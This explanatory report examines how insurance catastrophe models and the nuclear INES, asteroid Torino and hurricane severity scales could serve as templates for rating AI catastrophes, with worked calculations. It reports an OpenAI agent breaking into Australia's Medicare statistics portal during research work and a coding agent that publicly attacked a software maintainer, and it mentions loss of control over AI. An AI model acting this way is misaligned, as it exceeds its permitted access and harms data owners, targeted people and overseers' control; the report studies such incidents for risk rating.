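# Nuclear, asteroid and hurricane severity scales as templates for rating AI catastrophes

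## Severity scales and the loss axis of a catastrophe model

Experts in several fields rate disasters by level instead of by cost. They rate nuclear events from 0 to 7, asteroid threats from 0 to 10, and hurricanes from 1 to 5. These severity scales sort events into ordered classes, called severity tiers, with higher numbers for worse events. An anchor separates each tier from the next and is a concrete threshold, such as a wind speed or a number of deaths.

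Insurers' main tool for rare disasters is the catastrophe model, a computer simulation of many possible disasters used to estimate the frequency and size of the losses. The model's loss axis is the quantity used to measure the size of each event. Insurers use dollars because that is what they will have to pay out.

AI has no settled severity scale or catastrophe model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risk by "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts do not agree on what it means. One option is to measure AI catastrophes in dollars, as insurers do. Another is to keep the insurers' type of model but replace dollars with severity tiers, so that the model reports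 how often events reach or exceed each tier. Judging the second option requires knowing how insurers produce their numbers and what kind of number a tier is.

### From simulated events to an exceedance curve

Insurers adopted catastrophe models because their own loss records were too short. Actuaries can price car insurance from recent claims, but the usual five to 25 years of loss history include few or no severe hurricanes. Hurricane Andrew exposed the problem in 1992. It cost $15.5 billion and led to the insolvency of nine insurance companies, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018).

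To make up for the missing history, modellers first simulate a large set of events, each with its own annual rate. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* gives 10,000 years as a common length for the simulation, meaning 10,000 years of activity under today's conditions rather than a reconstruction of the past. Next they calculate each event's intensity at every place it affects, for instance the strongest three-second gust at each point of a grid. A vulnerability curve converts the gust speed into a damage ratio, the share of a building's value that the storm destroys. The ratio has a spread around it because the same wind can damage neighbouring houses very differently. Finally, modellers apply the terms of the insurance contracts, such as deductibles and limits, to work out what the insurer owes. The result is an event loss table, which lists each event's annual frequency and loss in its own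 row.

That format also works for hazards other than weather. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same structure for frontier AI, with catastrophes that occur at random and cause losses of random size. The hard part is filling in the rows. For natural disasters, modellers traditionally expand a few hundred historical records into tens of thousands of simulated events (*From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, 2026). AI has no such record of past catastrophes to expand, so *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and loss for each. The idea comes from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

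Here are five AI incidents with invented figures, worst first:

| Event | Frequency per year | Loss ($ million) | Exceedance frequency per year | Return period (years) | Frequency × loss ($ million per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power grid failure | 0.002 | 20,000 | 0.002 | 500 | 40 |
| Attack on hospital software | 0.008 | 5,000 | 0.010 | 100 | 40 |
| Payments outage | 0.020 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 33 | 20 |
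| Theft of customer data | 0.070 | 200 | 0.100 | 10 | 14 |
| Runaway trading agent | 0.200 | 50 | 0.300 | 3.3 | 10 |

An exceedance frequency is the expected number of events per year at or above a given severity, found by adding up the frequencies from the top of the table down. The events that cost $1 billion or more are the grid failure, the hospital attack and the payments outage, so their exceedance frequency is 0.002 + 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.030 per year. The return period is one divided by that figure, about 33 years. Plotting each loss against its exceedance frequency gives the exceedance curve, a staircase that falls as the losses grow. With thousands of events, the steps are too small to see.

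A frequency is not yet a probability. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−frequency). For the billion-dollar events that is 1 − e^(−0.03) = 0.0296, just under 3%, so for rare events the two figures nearly agree. For common ones they part. All five incidents together have a frequency of 0.3 a year, yet the chance of at least one is 26%, because some years bring two or three. The formula also shows how little a return period promises: over any 33 years, the chance of at least one billion-dollar event is about 63%. (Actuaries often compute the return period from the yearly probability instead of the frequency, as Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, do. For the billion-dollar events that gives 33.8 years instead of 33.3.)

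Both of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for AI. A successful attack encourages imitators, so events may cluster, and a rate that fits this year's systems may not fit next year's. Clustering invalidates the conversion to a probability but doesn't change the expected number of events.

The average annual loss is the sum of each event's frequency multiplied by its loss, here $124 million. Insurers use it to help set premiums, but it hides the difference between rare, large losses and frequent, smaller ones. The grid failure and the hospital attack each contribute $40 million, though the grid failure costs four times as much and happens a quarter as often. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject the idea that risk is probability times consequence. They write, "A single number is not a big enough concept", and treat the curve itself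 as the risk.

Kaplan and Garrick then decide that one curve is also too little, and ask for a family of curves to show uncertainty about the frequencies themselves. They use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, even imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. There are no 500-year records of AI-run power grids, so a modeller's figure of 0.002 a year is a belief about a frequency, and another modeller could defensibly believe it is 0.0002.

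### The worst event and the year's total

Insurers draw two curves from the same event table. The occurrence exceedance probability curve gives the chance that the largest single loss in a year exceeds a given amount. The aggregate exceedance probability curve gives the chance that the year's total losses exceed that amount. With the invented figures, the chance that the worst event of a year costs $100 million or more is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The chance that the year's total reaches $100 million is higher, at 11.1%, because it includes years in which two $50 million trading failures add up to that amount.

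The two curves are identical if no year has more than one event, and they can differ widely when several events a year are likely. Homer and Li note that people often confuse them. Primary insurers use the worst-event curve to help decide how much reinsurance to buy. The rating agency AM Best asks insurers for two points on that curve, the 100-year loss for wind and the 250-year loss for earthquake.

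When a model uses tiers instead of dollars, the worst-event curve is easier to keep than the annual-total curve, because finding a year's worst event only requires ranking the events. Finding the total requires adding them, and it is far from clear what two tier 2 events add up to.

### What arithmetic a tier allows

The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), who wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* in response to a British committee that had debated for seven years, without progress, whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. He argued that there are different kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave the scale intact.

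An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. Medians and percentiles are meaningful on such a scale, but strictly speaking, means and standard deviations are not. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so means are valid but "twice as warm" is not. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which allows all the usual arithmetic. Counting pennies is one example, which is why an insurer can add, average and compare losses.

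When severity tiers are averaged, the way they are numbered can change which system looks worse. Suppose one AI system causes two incidents of tier 2, and a rival causes one of tier 1 and one of tier 4. The first system averages 2 and the rival 2.5, so the rival looks worse. If tiers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are renumbered 1, 7, 8 and 9, their order is the same, but the first system averages 7 and the rival 5, so the first system looks worse. The number of incidents at or above a given tier stays the same under any renumbering that preserves the order.

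An exceedance frequency is valid on an ordinal scale because it depends only on the order of the tiers. The frequencies are on a ratio scale, so 0.03 a year is three times 0.01. The average annual loss and the annual-total curve have no counterpart on an ordinal scale. Stevens calls linear interpolation inside a class "wholly out of bounds", so frequencies for tiers 3 and 4 cannot be interpolated to give a frequency for a severity of 3.5.

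Statisticians have disputed these rules ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that software designers build the scale types into statistical packages while ignoring both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results. Such averages may be good enough for a psychology test, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two AI systems when changing the numeric labels can reverse the choice.

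### Harms without a price

Measuring loss in dollars would keep all the arithmetic, so any case against it has to rest on the harms themselves. Deaths are the familiar difficulty. The table ranks the hospital attack below the grid failure because it costs less, though it might well kill more people. An analyst can include a price for each death, but then the ranking may depend on that price. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for continual AI risk estimation, combines all harm into one loss figure in this way, with the caveat that anyone who wants to act on its ratings must first calibrate that loss for the relevant domain.

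For deaths, it is simpler to put the number of deaths directly on the loss axis. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the result an FN curve. Because deaths are a count, the axis is a ratio scale, on which sums and ratios are meaningful. Kaplan and Garrick allow several kinds of damage at once. With two kinds, such as deaths and property loss, their curve becomes a surface whose height is the probability of exceeding both a given number of deaths and a given amount of property loss.

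A severity scale and a loss axis both need a measurable quantity. TU Delft gives the example of a flooded wetland, whose area in square kilometres can be measured but may misstate the damage, because the habitat may recover quickly or slowly. Lost institutions and lost control are harder to measure, because nobody has a unit for a country whose courts or elections have stopped working, or for AI systems that people can no longer correct or switch off. Measuring loss in money also assumes that a later payment can make up for it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives this as its main objection to holding capital against AI harm, since some of that harm is irreversible and no payment from a reserve can undo it.

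### Replacing the loss axis

The proposal being tested keeps the event set but replaces the loss axis with severity tiers and reports an exceedance frequency for each. At the step where an insurer's model converts damage into money, the new model assigns each event to a tier using the tier's anchors. A tier's exceedance frequency is the summed frequency of all events in that tier or above. Modellers who are unsure of an event's tier can split the event between tiers. For example, an attack with a frequency of 0.008 that is certain to reach tier 3 and has a 30% chance of reaching tier 4 adds 0.008 to tier 3's exceedance frequency and 0.0024 to tier 4's.

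An actuarial teaching example already comes close to this. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) builds its first curve from five hurricanes, one per category, each with a probability and a loss. The yearly probability of a Category 3 or stronger storm is 0.0199, a return period of about 50 years. That probability can be calculated without the loss column, because the losses only rank the storms, but the average annual loss of 278,000 cannot.

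The levels of a severity scale need defined thresholds, because severity terms mean different things in different fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that insurers call a loss catastrophic from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, while many people in AI policy use the word for harm on the scale of a society. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that two state AI laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risks as those that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Because meeting either threshold is enough, one tier can cover both casualties and financial damage without putting a dollar value on a life, though this also places 51 serious injuries in the same class as a loss of more than $1 billion.

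### What a tier can grade

The existing scales grade different things, and the meaning of a frequency depends on what is graded. Hurricane categories grade the intensity of a hazard, measured by wind speed, regardless of what lies in the storm's path. The Torino scale for asteroids grades a forecast threat. Its levels already include the chance of a collision, so the frequency of a Torino level would be the rate at which astronomers find worrying objects, not the rate at which objects hit the Earth.

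On the nuclear scale and the UK's cyber scale, officials rate events that have happened. Aviation and nuclear regulators also grade the consequences of possible failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does the same for AI harms, using coarse bands such as orders of magnitude because AI lacks the historical data for precise figures. A catastrophe model needs tiers for possible consequences because its events are simulated. Ratings of real events can be used to check the model if the two scales have matching anchors.

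AI companies also grade systems. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber risk describe what a model can do, and a model can reach Critical before anyone is harmed. To convert such a level into an amount of harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjust for how widely the company releases the model. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is based on expected harm, so a model can reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

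## The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale

Governments rate nuclear events from 0 to 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who developed it in 1990. Several accidents in the 1980s had received international press coverage, and governments had no common way to tell the public how serious each one was. France and Japan already had their own scales, and earthquake scales offered another precedent.

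The rules are in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009), usually called the 2008 edition. In 2018, delegates from 51 countries reviewed a draft revision that took account of the Fukushima accident (IAEA, 2018). In a January 2026 directive, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still tells its staff to use the 2008 edition.

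The scale is a useful precedent for AI because its developers had to rate deaths, contamination and failed safeguards on a single set of levels, and they did so without assigning a monetary value to any of them.

### How an event gets its level

Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Officials look at three areas: harm to people and the environment, damage to the radiological barriers inside a facility, and loss of defence in depth, meaning the several independent safety barriers that keep one failure from doing harm. They rate the event in each area that applies and keep the highest result. The main anchors, simplified, are these:

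| Level | People and environment | Radiological barriers | Defence in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, major accident | Release above about 50,000 TBq | | |
| 6, serious accident | Release of about 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | | |
| 5, accident with wider consequences | Release of about 500 to 5,000 TBq, or several deaths | More than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts | |
| 4, accident with local consequences | Release of tens to hundreds of TBq, or one death | More than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive contents escape from the fuel | |
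| 3, serious incident | Radiation burns or another non-lethal injury | Very high dose rates in a working area | Near accident with no safeguard left |
| 2, incident | A member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts | High dose rates in a working area | Significant failure of safeguards |
| 1, anomaly | A member of the public exceeds the legal annual dose | | Minor failure with ample safeguards left |

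The scale measures releases in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131, and one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Accidents release a mixture of isotopes, some far more harmful than others, so officials multiply the release of each isotope by a conversion factor before adding them up. The factor is 40 for caesium-137, 10,000 for plutonium-239 and effectively zero for noble gases such as xenon. The manual gives the example of a reactor fire that released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. The total is between 500 + 20 × 40 = 1,300 TBq and 700 + 40 × 40 = 2,300 TBq, so the fire is a Level 5 accident.

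The scale's developers wanted severity to rise about tenfold with each level, and the thresholds for radioactive releases follow that pattern. The thresholds for deaths rise less evenly, from one death at Level 4 to more than three at Level 5 and more than 30 at Level 6. They include only deaths from acute radiation exposure, not deaths from cancers that appear decades later.

The IAEA chose to rate large accidents by how much radioactive material they release rather than by the dose people receive, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when a reactor has failed badly. A rating based on doses would make such an accident look minor.

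In another worked example, two people broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source for scrap, and four people died. The release was about a hundredth of the Level 4 threshold for such sources, but four deaths are enough for Level 5, so the event is Level 5 under the highest-result rule.

An event's INES rating is the highest of its levels in three areas. This rule is valid on an ordinal scale because it only requires levels to be ranked. But it assumes that a given level is equally serious in every area. For example, it treats a core melt inside an intact containment as about as serious as several deaths, which the developers could decide only by judgement. The rule also doesn't add severity across areas, so an event at Level 3 in all three is still rated Level 3.

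### A place for near misses

Most of the events that INES covers are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody, so a scale of actual harm would rate them all 0. INES therefore uses a defence-in-depth criterion, applied in steps, to separate the worrying failures from the trivial ones.

To rate a near miss, officials first ask how bad the event could have been if every safeguard had failed, and rate that worst case using the criteria for actual harm. The near miss can be rated no higher than Level 3 if the worst case is Level 5 or higher, Level 2 if it is Level 3 or 4, and Level 1 if it is Level 2. Next, officials consider how many safeguards still worked. Finally, they can add a level for signs of wider problems, such as a single fault that disabled several safeguards at once, inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture. The theft of a radioactive source in the most dangerous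 category is rated Level 3 while the source is missing, even if nobody has come near it.

Near misses never rate above Level 3 on INES, so they cannot rank alongside a major release, but they share the lower levels with real injuries. A Level 3 event may be a radiographer's burned hand or a reactor that was one failure away from an accident. If a catastrophe model adopted INES unchanged, its exceedance frequency for Level 3 would combine both kinds of event, and a reader could not tell how many injuries to expect.

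### Who rates, and what they leave out

Countries voluntarily rate events on their own territory. Each has a national officer who posts the rating on an IAEA network for any event that reaches Level 2 or attracts international attention, within 24 hours if possible. In the United States, NRC staff propose the level, usually within 48 hours. The companies that run the plants have no duty to use the scale, according to the NRC's *Event scale* page. If the facts are still unclear, officials issue a provisional rating and later explain any difference from the final one.

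The scale covers only civil uses. It excludes harm to patients from their own medical treatment and "security-related events or malicious acts to deliberately expose people to radiation".

The IAEA also warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants, organisations or countries. Countries report minor events differently, and officials find it hard to draw the line between Level 0 and Level 1 consistently. Events at Level 2 and above are so few, and vary so much from year to year, that comparisons mean little. The same problems affect any frequency calculated from the ratings, and a high count of low-level events may reflect only diligent reporting.

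### Three accidents

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators switched off the emergency pumps because they believed the system still held enough water. The manual has a worked example that closely follows the accident without naming it. More than 10% of the fuel melted, but the containment held, and the largest possible dose to anyone outside was 0.8 millisieverts. The event would score 0 for harm to people and the environment and could score no higher than Level 3 for defence in depth. It is rated Level 5 under the barriers criterion, which the developers included for accidents like this one, where the core melts and only the last barrier protects the public.

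The 1986 Chernobyl accident is the standard for Level 7. The worked example for it lists releases of 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 TBq of caesium-137 and 10,000 TBq of strontium-90, which has a conversion factor of 20. Together they are equivalent to 5.4 million TBq of iodine-131, more than a hundred times the Level 7 boundary.

The Fukushima rating took a month to reach Level 7. The tsunami struck on 11 March 2011, and in the following days Japan recorded eight separate events at Fukushima Daiichi and neighbouring Fukushima Daini, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011). On 18 March the regulator provisionally rated reactors 1, 2 and 3 at Level 5 each. On 12 April it replaced those three ratings with a single Level 7 (NucNet, *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*) and left reactor 4 at Level 3.

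The rating changed because of new estimates of the release, which Japan's industry ministry, METI, set out in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). The regulator estimated 370,000 TBq from the condition of the reactors, and a separate safety commission estimated 630,000 TBq from radiation measurements. Both figures are far above 50,000 TBq. Conditions at the plant had not worsened that week, and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan published *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) to explain this to the public. The Level 7 rating was also provisional. METI expected a committee of specialists to set the official level after investigators had found the causes and confirmed measures to prevent a recurrence.

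Merging the reactors into one event replaced three events at Level 5 with one at Level 7, which reduced the number of events at Level 5 or above even though the accident's rating rose. People modelling AI catastrophes would face the same choice when one faulty system fails in many companies on the same day. Their frequencies would depend on whether they counted that as one event or hundreds, so they would need a rule before they started counting.

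METI noted in its announcement that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much as Chernobyl. Both accidents are rated Level 7 because that level has no upper limit. If the tenfold steps continued, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then be Level 9, and Fukushima would be Level 7 by the regulator's estimate or Level 8 by the commission's.

### A scale without a top

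The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a replacement later in 2011, modelled on the magnitude scale for earthquakes. He takes the release R, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent, and calculates

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

The factor of 20 keeps the results close to INES levels for a few reference accidents. Each whole step represents a tenfold increase in the release. The scale allows decimals and has no maximum. In *Nuclear accidents*, Smythe rates Chernobyl 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5.

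A gap of 0.5 means Chernobyl released about three times as much as Fukushima, not ten times. Fukushima's magnitude of 7.5 implies a release of about 1.6 million TBq. That is well above both of the April 2011 estimates, which would give magnitudes of 6.9 and 7.1. So the decimal point suggests more precision than the release estimates support.

Three Mile Island is a harder case. Smythe rates it 7.9, above Fukushima, which implies a release of about 4 million TBq. The IAEA's worked example puts the release orders of magnitude below the Level 4 threshold, which is tens of terabecquerels. Smythe argues that a large release need not cause much harm, and that US authorities suppressed evidence of the harm this one caused. The first argument does not explain the difference, because his magnitude and the INES thresholds are both supposed to be based on the amount released. A continuous scale removes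 the upper limit on ratings, but it does not settle the experts' disagreement about how much the plant released.

### Levels compared with costs

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared both scales with the financial cost of accidents. They collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for each death. They found INES levels for only 72 of the accidents. The share with a level ranged from 74% in Western Europe to 20% in North America.

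Across the rated accidents, they fitted a straight line:

log₁₀(cost in $ million) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

Each extra level goes with a cost about 2.7 times higher (10^0.43), rather than the intended ten. The slope against Smythe's magnitude is 1.7, so each level also goes with a release about 50 times larger. Levels 3 and 4 do not differ detectably in cost, and a Level 3 event at Sellafield in England in 1955 cost slightly more than Three Mile Island did.

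Fukushima cost $166 billion. To sit on the line it would need a level of 10.6. The same calculation for the other two accidents gives the last column here:

| Accident | INES level | Smythe's magnitude | Cost ($ billion) | Level implied by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 5 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Chernobyl | 7 | 8.0 | 32 | 9.0 |
| Fukushima | 7 | 7.5 | 166 | 10.6 |

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that INES was never meant to measure cost, so the cost comparison does not justify their conclusion that the scale is inconsistent. The table does show that accidents rated at level 7 can differ greatly. Chernobyl released more radioactive material, but Fukushima cost five times as much. Anyone who adds levels above 7 has to decide whether release or cost matters more.

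### What the accidents imply about frequency

Wheatley and colleagues estimate that accidents costing at least $20 million happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year across the 388 reactors then operating. They combined that rate with a curve fitted to the costs of accidents since 1980. In the most pessimistic version of their model, damage on the scale of Fukushima occurs on average once every 75 years, on the scale of Chernobyl every 40 years, and on the scale of Three Mile Island every 15 years. That gives even odds of Fukushima-scale damage within about 50 years. In the most optimistic version, the yearly chance of such damage is 0.54% instead of 1.3%, or about once every 185 years. They describe the uncertainty as "tremendous".

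Smythe counts four accidents with magnitudes above 7 in his data, so he expects one every 12 to 15 years. He objects that INES, with two Level 7 accidents in 60 years, suggests only one every 30. But the two estimates count different accidents. His four include Three Mile Island, whose magnitude is disputed, and a 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which is Level 6 on INES. The frequency of top-tier events depends on where the tier's threshold is set, and moving it can easily double that frequency.

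Both studies also find a gap in the record, with no accidents between magnitudes 5.2 and 7.3 and then four close together. Wheatley and colleagues call these outliers "dragon kings", extreme events that do not follow the pattern of smaller ones, and suggest that an accident can escalate uncontrollably once it passes a certain point. The evidence is thin, because the test included only 15 accidents and one of the four outliers is in dispute. If they are right, nobody can estimate the frequency of the worst tier by extending the trend of the lower ones.

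Improvement in the lower tiers can also hide a growing share of extreme accidents. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry improved its training and safety analysis. Accidents became less frequent and the typical one cost about 3.5 times less, but a larger share were extremely expensive. Someone who watched only the ordinary accidents would have seen steady progress up to 2011. AI developers who report fewer minor incidents may be similarly misled.

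Accident costs in this data vary so widely that the average depends almost entirely on the worst accident the modeller allows. If nothing can cost more than Fukushima, the average accident above $20 million costs $1.5 billion. If the limit is a hundred times higher, the average is $20 billion. The same change in the limit raises the chance that such an accident costs more than $1 billion only from 11.0% to 11.6%. This favours tiers over dollars, because an average annual loss would rest on a guess about the worst case, while the frequency of accidents at or above a middle tier would hardly depend on it.

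### Rating an AI near miss

In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. This one was working on health research in June, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

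If nobody was harmed through the files, the breach scores 0 on people and environment. The barriers criterion has a rough parallel. INES assigns Level 2 or 3 when radioactive material reaches an area not designed for it, and an outside agent obtaining non-public files is a similar leak. However, there is no unit like the terabecquerel for measuring how much leaked.

Defence in depth fits better. At least two safeguards failed, namely whatever should have stopped the agent from breaking in and the portal's own access controls. The worst possible outcome sets the maximum rating, and for a radioactive source officials calculate it from the isotope and the amount. For the agent, it depends on what officials think they are rating. If they are rating the breach of this portal, the worst outcome may be a leak of health statistics, and the breach is Level 1. If they are rating an agent that breaks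 into systems during routine work, the next system could belong to a hospital or a power company, and Level 3 is reasonable. An AI scale would need a rule for choosing between these readings. The second seems closer to the purpose of the criterion, which is to reveal weaknesses that luck has hidden.

The delay in disclosing the breach could raise its INES rating by one level. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later showed delays on the government's side too. INES calls for notice within a day, which is feasible because a nuclear operator and its regulator are normally in the same country. Here the developer and the portal were in different countries. For radioactive shipments that cross borders,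 the IAEA suggests that the country where the harm occurs should do the rating, or the sender's country if only the controls failed. Under that rule, Australia would rate a breach that caused harm, and the United States would rate one in which only the controls failed. Neither country can start until the developer tells it about the breach.

### Escalation criteria tested on ten AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The rules take the form of eight questions, in order:

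1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did the AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
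5. Has harm of a recognised type reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible outcomes are to escalate, alert other countries, or discard. A yes to question 3 means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and Machado (2026) explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that such cases leave little time to intervene and that no one organisation can see the whole path from the risk to the harm.

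The researchers walked ten cases through the questions:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage using an AI coding tool | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexualised deepfakes | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaigns using AI | Escalate |
| Russian propaganda seeded into AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database of a platform for AI agents | Alert |
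| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot, AI role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military AI targeting | Discard |
| Failure to report a violent user to the authorities | Discard |

The exposed database is the clearest near miss. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was Level 2 or 3, but an attacker could have caused Level 4 or 5 harm. As in INES, the near miss received a rating, but a lower one than the full harm would have received.

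The Medicare breach would probably be an alert under these rules, like the coding agent. The wording of question 3 would also allow officials to decide that OpenAI had lost control of its agent, which would make the breach an escalation. Many existing rules would not cover it if no harm followed. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require developers to report an incident only after it causes harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it has led to death, injury or property damage.

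Ten cases are too few to show how often the rules fail, and the people who wrote the rules also judged the results. They concede that other assessors might have placed some cases differently. The results are more useful for showing where a severity scale has problems.

Four of the five escalated cases were intentional (the espionage, the deepfakes and the two Russian operations), so the INES exclusion of malicious acts would remove them all. Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion and rejected it, because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours and do not need it to decide on a response. They cite the international health rules, which apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The case for including malicious acts is at least as strong for a catastrophe model, because a model without them would give only the frequency of accidents, which readers could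 easily mistake for the whole risk. Modellers who want to keep accidents and malicious acts apart can calculate an exceedance frequency for each and add the two.

The scale also had no way to combine categories of harm. INES has the same limitation because of its highest-result rule. The deepfake and psychological harm cases each scored Level 3 in several categories and Level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe. The paper is also unclear about how the two cases escalated. It attributes the escalation to the severity question, which requires Level 4, but the researchers had already grouped the individual harms together by then.

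Psychological harm is harder to rate because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. Counting it as an incident would mean responding to it without end, but if it isn't counted, nobody responds. They suggest following the practice of banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and investigate when losses rise above it. A catastrophe model could not represent a standing condition, since each row of its event table needs a number of occurrences per year. Modellers could add a row for a sudden rise above the normal level, but every tier would still omit the harm at the normal level.

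## The Torino and Palermo scales for asteroid impacts

Astronomers rate asteroid impacts that may never happen, often decades in advance, whereas officials apply INES after something has gone wrong. The Torino scale is meant for the public and uses whole numbers from 0 to 10. Specialists use the Palermo scale, a decimal that compares the risk from one asteroid with the ordinary risk from all the others. Warnings about catastrophic AI are also forecasts, and at least two proposals for rating them copy the Torino scale.

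Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented an early version of the Torino scale at a United Nations conference in 1995. Astronomers adopted a revised version at a workshop in Torino, Italy, in June 1999, and the International Astronomical Union endorsed it. Binzel hoped to prevent scares like the one in March 1998, when the New York Post covered asteroid 1997 XF11 under the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye", according to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*.

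### Probability and energy on one grid

To find a Torino level, astronomers need the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth on a particular date and the energy the impact would release. They measure the energy in megatons of TNT. (The largest hydrogen bomb ever exploded released about 50.) The two numbers pick out a box on a grid:

| Chance of collision | 1 to 100 megatons (local destruction) | 100 to 100,000 megatons (regional devastation) | Over 100,000 megatons (global catastrophe) |
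|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1% to 99% | 3 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Under 1% | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1, 2 or 6 |

Sloping lines divide the boxes that contain several levels, so that a higher probability or a higher energy leads to a higher level.

The grid has two dimensions and the levels have only one, so Binzel had to rank the boxes against each other. He put every certain collision above every uncertain one. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs released roughly 100 million megatons. If astronomers found another like it with a 98% chance of hitting, it would be Level 7. A certain impact of one megaton would be Level 8, although the first threat's expected energy is 98 million times larger.

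NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) says that a higher Torino value indicates a "more extraordinary" event. That describes the step from 7 to 8 poorly, since one-megaton impacts happen every few decades. The ranking also makes the Torino levels unsuitable as tiers in a catastrophe model. The frequency of "Level 7 or above" would combine possible global catastrophes with local ones that are certain to happen. Using the levels as tiers would also count probability twice, because a catastrophe model already has a separate column for frequency.

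The sloping lines give more weight to probability than to energy. An asteroid leaves Level 0 when its energy in megatons multiplied by its probability to the power 1.5 reaches 0.0001. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, compare this with the expected energy (probability times energy) and conclude that the Torino scale gives too little weight to very large impacts. By the rule above, an 8-megaton impact reaches Level 1 at a probability of 0.054%, or an expected energy of 0.0043 megatons. An 80,000-megaton impact needs an expected energy about 22 times higher to reach the same level.

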